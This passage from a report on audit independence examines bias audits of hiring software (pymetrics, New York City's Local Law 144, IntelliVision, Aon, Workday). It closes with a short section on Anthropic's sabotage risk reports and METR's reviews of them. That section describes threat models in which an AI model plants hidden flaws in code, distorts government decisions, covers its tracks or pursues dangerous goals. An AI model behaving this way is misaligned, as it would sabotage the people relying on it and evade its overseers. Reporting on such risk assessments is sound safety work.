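The 25.87% figure includes every application by a Black applicant to a position with adverse impact, even the successful ones. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded, about 7% of the total. Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such a position, but the share in the paper is 30.7%.

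The paper also reports results for the combinations of race and sex that the 2021 audit left out. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate among a larger number of smaller groups, which tends to lower the ratio.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and could not tell whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. They also expect they missed some adverse impact, because most applicants did not state their race and many positions had too few applicants who did.

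The "monocultures" of the title are markets in which many employers rely on one vendor. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the share would have been about 3%. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for up to 330 days. The paper's headline figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, is less reliable because only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the figure represents about 20 people. Even an independent auditor could not have found this pattern by examining a single employer.

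### Choice of analysis and the fee

The 2026 results do not refute the 2021 audit. Wilson and colleagues examined a test that pymetrics ran on each model separately before release, using its reference group, rather than on data pooled across jobs. Bommasani and colleagues measured the same kind of ratio after release, among the people who applied. A model could pass before release and still show adverse impact later if a job's applicants differed from the reference group, and the yearly re-test might have missed the problem or come too late. The later study's data also go back to 2018, before the audit, and some clients had customised versions that the auditors expressly did not vouch for. Bommasani and colleagues do not try to distinguish between these explanations.

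A better comparison is the later audit that pymetrics commissioned from BABL AI in 2023 to meet New York City's audit law, which allows pooled data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) is based on a test that pymetrics itself ran on its 2022 applications. BABL AI reviewed the procedure and samples of the data. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.915, and pymetrics passed the audit.

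The unpaid researchers got 0.90 when they pooled the data for 2018 to 2022. The two figures cover somewhat different periods and employers, but their closeness suggests that pymetrics calculated its figure honestly. The conclusion changed when the researchers split the data by position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, observes that the researchers disputed only the question the company had asked, not its arithmetic.

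Payment could still have played a part, because a company that pays for an audit usually helps decide what it covers. In 2020 pymetrics secured a narrow scope, and in 2023 it had an obvious interest in pooled figures. But both have innocent explanations, since federal regulators had chosen the four-fifths rule and the city allowed pooling. An unpaid team that took on the same narrow question in 2020 would probably have reached the same answer, because the answer depended mostly on what the code did. These studies do not compare paid and unpaid auditors answering the same question with the same data, so they cannot isolate the effect of the fee. They do give regulators a strong reason to require a separate ratio for each position, whoever pays the auditor.

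Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to have the researchers report any repairs it was making, but the paper mentions none. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data, or even to ask applicants for their race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union did with very large online platforms in its Digital Services Act of 2022.

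## New York City's mandatory bias audits

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their 2020 audits. New York City has since made bias audits compulsory. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website.

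New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its law is therefore the best available test of a compromise in which the government requires the audit and prescribes the calculations, while the companies involved choose and pay the auditor. Paid auditors reported unfavourable figures fairly often. The bigger problems were that most employers published nothing, many published audits lacked the race or sex of a large share of applicants, and the city did little to check compliance.

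### What employers must test and publish

The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The combinations go beyond what pymetrics let its auditors examine in 2020. The law requires no figures on age or disability.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor compares each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. The choice of cut-off can change the result a lot. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation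 lower. About 45% of that group and 55% of the other will score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.64.

The employer has to post the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the date it began using the tool. It must also post the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each group, and the number of people assessed whose race or sex was unknown. The auditor's full report can stay private.

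The audits have no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. Other discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them.

The city's rule illustrates how to do the audit with an imaginary employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and the rule includes no comment on this result. The example also shows how small the samples can be. It includes only twelve Asian women, and some other groups have four members, so one person's score can move a group's ratio by a third. Auditors may leave out a group only if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

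Auditors must normally use records of the tool's decisions about real people. They may pool records from many employers, and DCWP does not require those employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Pymetrics relied on this permission in 2023, and the study of four million applications showed how much pooling can hide. An employer that has already used the tool must add its own records to the pool, but the rule sets no minimum share. Auditors may use test data from any source if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term that DCWP leaves them to define.

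An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Who counts as independent

The rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment". It disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool, or has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company.

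These exclusions cover little beyond a vendor's own staff and shareholders. The bans on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so there is no cooling-off period. An auditor could leave the vendor's sales department a month before the audit, provided the job had not involved this tool, or join the vendor a month afterwards. The rule does not mention the audit fee, and nobody seems to treat it as a disqualifying interest. The audited company can therefore pick the auditor, negotiate the price and decide a year later whether to hire the same firm again.

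The city does not test competence either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and the rule asks for no licence, qualification or experience.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners in the first months of enforcement and found little agreement on what an auditor is. Many of the interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had done their audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough. These in-house audits look like a plain breach of the ban on employment relationships.

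Several of the interviewees' firms also sold clients advice on data management, legal compliance or the responsible use of AI. Two interviewees said this work was more lucrative than the audits, and both declined to call themselves auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but New York's rule has no such ban. Interviewees disagreed on whether it should. Two worried that the fee itself might compromise independence, while another said that working closely with clients on their data had made the audits better.

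### What auditors could see

All the duties in the law fall on the employer. DCWP's guidance says that the vendor is not responsible for auditing its tool, and the law does not require vendors to hand over data. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are based elsewhere. But the vendor often holds the records that the auditor needs.

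One interviewee described vendors as the only adversary in the process and said that getting the data had required an aggressive stance. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Auditors often had to work through a database or interface that released only some of the records. None of this breaks the law, which does not specify what an auditor is entitled to see. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the published audits seldom describe the access auditors had.

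Employers could be difficult too. Some were "frugal" with their data until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Clients who did not record race or sex sometimes insisted that, for that reason, their tools could not be biased.

Being able to choose which records to use also makes it easy to improve a result. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily" pick rows that would look excellent, but said they would never do so themselves. DCWP lets employers limit the data to a particular region or period, and says only that the audit should explain why.

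These recollections come from a small group. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part. Auditors may also prefer to blame vendors for shortcomings in their own reports. But the interviews are consistent with the law, under which a vendor that refuses to cooperate risks losing a customer but faces no fine.

### Why so few employers publish

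*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites for audits in autumn 2023, as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each search. They found 18 employers with an audit report, 13 with the notice telling applicants about the tool, and 11 with both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

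The figures can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer that gives a score the same weight as a résumé. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and an outsider has no way to tell which.

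Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It describes what the public can know, and not a category of employer. When an employer has posted nothing, they list seven possible explanations:

- It does not use an automated tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
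- It sends applicants the notice by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these are lawful. As in Golding's model, outsiders cannot tell firms with nothing to report from firms hiding bad news. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

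The narrow definition came late in the process. According to Groves and colleagues, vendors and large employers lobbied for it, while civil society groups warned that it would let employers declare themselves exempt. But the city did not accept one hiring platform's proposal to replace the independent auditor with an internal team.

Some employers also appear to have withheld bad results. Several auditors told the researchers that clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that remained public were below 0.8, whereas auditors said in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market fail to meet that threshold.

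As long as the city rarely checks, an employer with a bad audit may be financially safer breaking the publication rule than obeying it. Under Wright and colleagues' reading of the law, fines of $1,500 a day would total at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs.

The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also missed some documents, and follow-up emails revealed two more audits. That supports the researchers' other conclusion, that ordinary applicants would rarely find an audit even where one existed.

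### Unfavourable results from paid auditors

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Three of the 11 auditors produced over half of the reports: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%). The reports came from 31 employers and vendors, including only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the researchers work for the ACLU, which has brought complaints against hiring vendors, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the work.

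In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found nine such ratios out of 386 (2.3%) in their earlier, smaller sample. Much of the gap comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and were spread randomly across audits with 23 ratios each, about 41% of the audits would contain at least one.

All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' data came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The researchers treated each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, and 23% of the sets had a low ratio. In 41% of these low-ratio sets, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern, and chance in small groups probably explains some of their low ratios.

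Even so, auditors paid by the companies they audited did report unfavourable numbers, and the companies posted them. This counts against a simple story of capture, in which clients buy clean results. The prescribed arithmetic probably helps, because an auditor has little room for judgement once the data are fixed, unlike the accountants who had to decide whether a client's books complied with ambiguous rules.

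That protection is incomplete, because auditors do not always follow the formula. The rule requires dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of audits had at least one that did. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, and DCI explained that its method of combining data sometimes led to a different comparison group. Dividing by a lower rate inflates the other ratios. If the top group's rate is 50% and another group's is 38%, the correct ratio is 0.76, but an auditor who divides by the second-highest rate of 45% will report 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues attribute these cases to differing interpretations and do not allege that anyone did this to make a client look better.

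Auditors have much more freedom when they add a verdict. One auditor, BABL AI, stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues cite its audits of software from Eightfold, another hiring vendor, as evidence of this. They found no published BABL AI audit that said a tool had failed in any respect. The public record doesn't show whether the firm had only good tools to audit or whether clients whose tools failed kept the reports private.

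The researchers also looked for 2024 successors to the 25 reports they had from 2023 and found only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year. Eleven of the 13 used the same auditor again, one changed auditor, and one named no auditor in either year. This suggests that companies don't routinely switch auditors after a bad result. It also means that an auditor can reasonably hope for repeat business, which is the usual worry about auditors who depend on their clients. The evidence for both points is weak, because it covers only two years and excludes unpublished audits.

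Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Others appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous year's audit.

### Missing race and sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. This excluded some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, those left out far outnumbered those included.

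To show how much missing race data matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest impact ratios that each audit's data allowed. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and another *x* applicants have no recorded race. If all the unknown applicants belong to the group, its selection rate is *s* / (*a* + *x*) if the tool rejected them all and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*) if it selected them all. Dividing each rate by the top group's rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

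If a group has 200 known applicants, 80 of whom were selected, and the top group's selection rate is 45%, the published impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, which is above four-fifths. But if another 100 applicants have no recorded race, the group's true selection rate could be as low as 80 / 300, or 27%, if all 100 belong to the group and none were selected. It could be as high as 180 / 300, or 60%, if all 100 belong to the group and were selected. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

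The range is so wide partly because it allows all 100 people to belong to one group. It narrows considerably with a little more information:

| What we assume about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number could belong to the group, and we don't know how many the tool selected | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Any number could belong to the group, but the employer discloses that the tool selected 42 of the 100 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
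| Exactly 20 belong to the group, and we don't know how many the tool selected | 0.81 | 1.01 |

The employer can calculate the figure in the second row with almost no extra work, since it knows which applicants the tool selected even if it doesn't know their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring this figure. The third row is based on the assumption that the group makes up a fifth of the unknown applicants, the same share as among the known ones. The top group's rate is 45% in all three rows, though missing data could change that too.

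Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8 when the researchers allowed all of those applicants to belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. The researchers consider the first assumption unlikely to hold, but they also doubt the second, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. The percentages measure how often a published ratio above 0.8 fails to rule out adverse impact, not how many tools have it.

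DCWP forbids auditors to fill gaps in the data by inferring applicants' race or sex, for example from their names, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that this still happens. One described a client who had no data on sex and assumed that half the applicants were women because half the population is.

### Random scores and repeated results

DCWP allows an employer that collects no data on race to use test data instead, and has set no standards for that data. The employer must explain why it used test data and where the data came from. Apart from those disclosures, an employer that collects less data about its applicants gives its auditor more freedom to make data up.

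About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical records, and the researchers could not identify the source in the remaining 9%. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a standard Python random number function. If every score comes from the same random distribution regardless of the applicant's race, the impact ratios in a large sample will be close to 1 for any hiring tool, because the tool plays no part in producing them. In another case, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate. One auditor presented results based only on test data in a dashboard with traffic-light colours, and every result was green.

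Test data can be legitimate. For example, an auditor could feed a tool pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores change. But using random numbers satisfies the law just as well as running a careful experiment.

Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that different employers had posted seemingly identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of HireVue tools with some identical figures. DCI, which HireVue had hired in 2023, conducted all of these audits. The researchers call the repeats "silent duplicates" because the reports don't identify them.

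The city's notice allows several employers to rely on one audit if each has supplied its own records, although Wright and colleagues, who also found duplicates, thought each employer had to publish a unique report. These companies may therefore have done nothing wrong. But an applicant to Pfizer can't tell from a shared audit how Pfizer's own applicants fared, and an employer with severe adverse impact could post a reassuring figure based almost entirely on other companies' data.

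### Enforcement before and after the Comptroller's audit

DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public, which suits this law poorly because applicants can rarely detect violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, but 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator advised the caller to raise the complaint with the employer.

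That last detail comes from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which performs many of these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

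No hearing has tested the 17 possible violations, and some companies may account for more than one. But some breaches should have been easy to spot. The law explicitly requires the date on which the employer began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits they studied.

The choice of companies may be more revealing than the count. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 came from Cornell and ACLU lists of companies with published audits. The city therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply. An employer that hid a bad audit, or never commissioned one, would not have been on either list.

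DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might look at some. The main gap therefore remains, because null compliance can persist indefinitely if the city relies on complaints from applicants who have never seen the audits.

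A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine to run DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where his work included addressing discrimination by AI. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that in the first months, DCWP sued a delivery company over unpaid wages, reached a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, and won a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases the firm lists involved Local Law 144.

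In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of the audit law as quiet and mentioned no penalty under it. It advised employers to prepare anyway, because the city could tighten enforcement quickly. DLA Piper suggested that employers have lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which may improve the audits but would keep any problems confidential. New York's City Council has passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

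Connecticut has borrowed parts of New York City's law, but not the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants and employees when an automated tool is a substantial factor in a decision about them. Courts hearing discrimination claims may also consider evidence that a company tested its tool for bias, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. That gives employers a reason to commission favourable tests, and leaves courts to decide how much weight to give a test when the defendant chose the tester.

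## IntelliVision, Aon and Workday: bias claims before regulators and courts

New York City's audit law binds employers, so a vendor can advertise a tool as unbiased without having to prove it under that law. Two older kinds of law do apply to vendors. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive product claims, and discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue and demand evidence. But Workday, one of the largest sellers of hiring software, has been able to withhold its bias tests from the applicants suing it because its lawyers controlled the testing.

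### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software, which it advertised as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had no evidence for this, or for its claim that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

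The FTC did not have to measure the bias itself, because US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it. The FTC argued that IntelliVision had none. Figures from outside the company also undermined its claims.

They came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which runs the standard comparison of face recognition software. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers cannot see and publishes the results under each developer's name. One measure is the false match rate, which is how often the software mistakes two different people for the same person. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, NIST found that this rate often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With a hundredfold difference, a million comparisons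 within each group might produce 10 false matches in one group and 1,000 in another. According to the FTC's complaint, NIST's tests placed IntelliVision's algorithms outside the top 100 for accuracy and showed that their error rates varied with sex and region of birth.

IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order dates from January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Before IntelliVision claims that its software is accurate or unbiased, it must have competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It must also keep a record of the method, the source of the images, the number of people in them, and anything that contradicts the result.

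The order still lets IntelliVision choose who runs the tests, including its own staff if they are qualified. The company does not have to publish the results. It paid no fine, but it could be fined for breaking the order.

The case also raised the question of what "bias" means in an advertisement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in a concurring statement that unequal error rates are not necessarily the only test of bias. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word, he thought the company had to be able to support every reasonable reading of it. A vendor that advertises a specific impact ratio for a specific group of applicants has much less to prove.

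### Aon's "no adverse impact"

Aon, a large consultancy and insurance broker, also sells hiring tests. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to investigate how Aon markets them. The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting* (2024) accuses the company of misleading employers by calling the tests "bias-free" and saying they have "no adverse impact".

The complaint covers three products. The ACLU alleges that ADEPT-15, a personality test, measures traits that closely track mental health disabilities, as Legal Dive reported. The second product, vidAssess-AI, is a video interview tool that builds on ADEPT-15. The ACLU cites Aon's own research on the third, gridChallenge, which uses games to assess cognitive ability. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), Aon reported that non-white test-takers scored lower on average than white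 test-takers, with the largest gap for Black test-takers.

A gap in average scores does not by itself disprove a claim of no adverse impact, because the impact ratio also depends on the employer's pass mark. As with New York's median rule, the same gap can produce a ratio above 0.8 at a lenient pass mark and well below 0.8 at a strict one. Aon might truthfully tell an employer with a lenient pass mark that the test had no adverse impact there, but it could not promise the same to every customer if the gap is large enough.

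Aon has responded that its assessments follow industry practice and legal guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. The ACLU's case consists of allegations, except for the score gap, which Aon itself reported. The ACLU had also filed an EEOC charge in late 2023 on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant who had to take two of the tests. That charge was still pending in mid-2024, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack*, and no finding against Aon by either agency had become public by early December 2026.

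Aon's documentation could also cause legal trouble for its customers. LFLegal's *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) alleges that MarketStar, an employer, had access to Aon's technical documents and used the tests "despite clear evidence of bias". This is also only an allegation, but a vendor's lawyer reading it might well conclude that Aon should have kept such research confidential.

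### What Workday says about its tests

Workday's software helps employers manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer had rejected him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed. In June 2026 she also let the applicants argue that Workday's software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag people.

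The applicants challenge three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job, Spotlight grades how well an application fits the requirements, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

Workday publicly expresses confidence in its test results. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a company statement that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". In Workday's *Trust by Design*, its chief responsible AI officer wrote that there is "no evidence" of such harm. *Trust by Design* also cites independent certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how a company manages AI, and certification does not show a tool's impact ratios.

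The applicants have not obtained the bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, and their own lawyers caused some of the delay. In the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had asked the court for bias-testing material in 2025 but never filed the further arguments it requested, and they lost when they pursued the request in 2026.

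### How a bias test becomes privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. To bring a bias test under this privilege, a company has its lawyers choose the data and the comparisons, shows the results only to people who need them for the legal advice, and does not use them for other business. If someone later sues, the company can refuse to hand over the test.

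In May 2026 Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge, accepted that Workday had done this. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she relied on Workday's account that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday supported this with a declaration from one of its own lawyers.

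The applicants argued that privilege covers communications and not facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler agreed with the principle but found an older case from Georgia more relevant. Under that decision, privilege protects a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse them, but not the raw data behind a statistical analysis. A lawyer's selection of jobs and groups to compare could therefore be privileged, while a list of applicants and their scores would not become privileged just because a lawyer had a copy.

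The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and only outside the lawsuit. Lin left the ruling in place on 24 June. It does not bind other courts, but Houston Harbaugh, whose newsletter is for lawyers defending employers and vendors, recommends it as a roadmap.

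An outside statistician could use applicant data to test the software without seeing Workday's analysis. But Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts say that customers own those data, so the court found that Workday did not control them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some employers had responded to the applicants' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

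She did order Workday to hand over workforce reports that it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. One of these, the EEO-1 report, counts a company's staff by race, sex and type of job. It could show that few people from one group work at the company, but not how the software scored applicants.

Workday has since used the lack of data in its defence. On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of those people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge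 to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. The privileged tests might not have filled either gap, since they may not have covered age or these people.

Workday also argues that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point against treating a rejection as proof that the software was responsible. But most applications fail anyway, so the similar outcomes don't show that the features have no effect. A proper comparison would need each group's rejection rates at both sets of employers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

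### Should bias tests be confidential?

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will look harder for problems if nobody can use the results against them. Workday (2023) made a similar argument to New York City when it opposed publishing full selection rates and impact ratios. It warned that readers might misinterpret the figures, which could push employers towards tests that give "less candid results". It asked the city to require only a summary of any adverse impact. The argument is plausible, and it fits O'Neil's experience of losing audit work because lawyers were nervous. If a private test leads a vendor to fix its tool, applicants benefit even if they never hear about the test.

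The objection is that a company can keep its bad results privileged and publish the good ones, and outsiders can't easily detect this selective reporting. Workday withholds its tests of Candidate Skills Match, for example, but has published a favourable analysis of Spotlight that it commissioned from an outside firm, Secretariat. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports "no evidence of disparate impact" among applicants for Workday's own jobs in the New York City area. The analysis covers six months and the five job profiles with the most applications, and leaves out anyone who did not state their race or gender.

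This does not show that the withheld results are bad. In Grossman's model, buyers would assume the worst, because they know that Workday has tested the tool and chosen not to show them the result. But a company with excellent results also has a reason to stay silent under privilege, since its lawyers may worry that revealing one test will open the others to inspection. Buyers can then infer little about the product from silence. They can also infer little from a vague public assurance, which Workday can give without risk as long as it does not rely on the tests in court. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who argues in court that it "tested for bias and found none" will probably have to produce the data.

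The IntelliVision case suggests that the FTC could challenge such assurances by asking Workday what evidence supports its statement that testing confirms its tools do no harm. If the only evidence were privileged, Workday would presumably have to disclose it or stop making the claim. But rejected applicants cannot use the FTC's powers themselves, and the agency does not have to act on their complaints.

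Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from those they run to comply with regulations. A vendor can then test its tool privately before a public audit. It may use the private results to fix the tool, so that a better audit result reflects a real improvement, or to find the customers or jobs with the best ratios, which makes the audit result misleading. A reader who sees only the final audit can't tell which happened.

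### Testing as a defence in California

Under California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to any defence against one. The quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing matter, as do its results and the employer's response to them. Testing therefore does not provide automatic immunity, and an employer that found an impact ratio of 0.6 and changed nothing could be worse off for having tested.

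These rules discourage secrecy, because an employer that wants credit for a good result has to disclose it. They may also weaken the privilege. Houston Harbaugh notes that as regulators push employers towards routine bias testing, plaintiffs can more easily argue that a test served an ordinary business purpose rather than providing legal advice.

An employer that relies on Workday's tests of Candidate Skills Match cannot show them to a court if Workday keeps them privileged. It could cite the published Spotlight analysis, but Workday cautions that the results are specific to its own use of the tool and may differ elsewhere. For a defence based on the scope and results of testing, the employer would do much better to test the tool on its own applicants.

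## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been much more open about its safety tests than Workday has about its bias tests. It publishes risk reports and lets an outside reviewer read some of what it leaves out of the public versions. The usual reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit. Several AI labs give METR free access to their models.

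From October 2025 to November 2026, METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low but was less satisfied with the company's reasoning. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's rating. In November, it concluded that Anthropic had understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

### How Anthropic assesses itself

Anthropic chooses which threats to consider, runs the tests, uses the results to argue for an overall level of risk, and decides whether to release the model. Its 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or distorting decisions inside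 a government, and estimated how much various factors reduced the danger of each. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not dependably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

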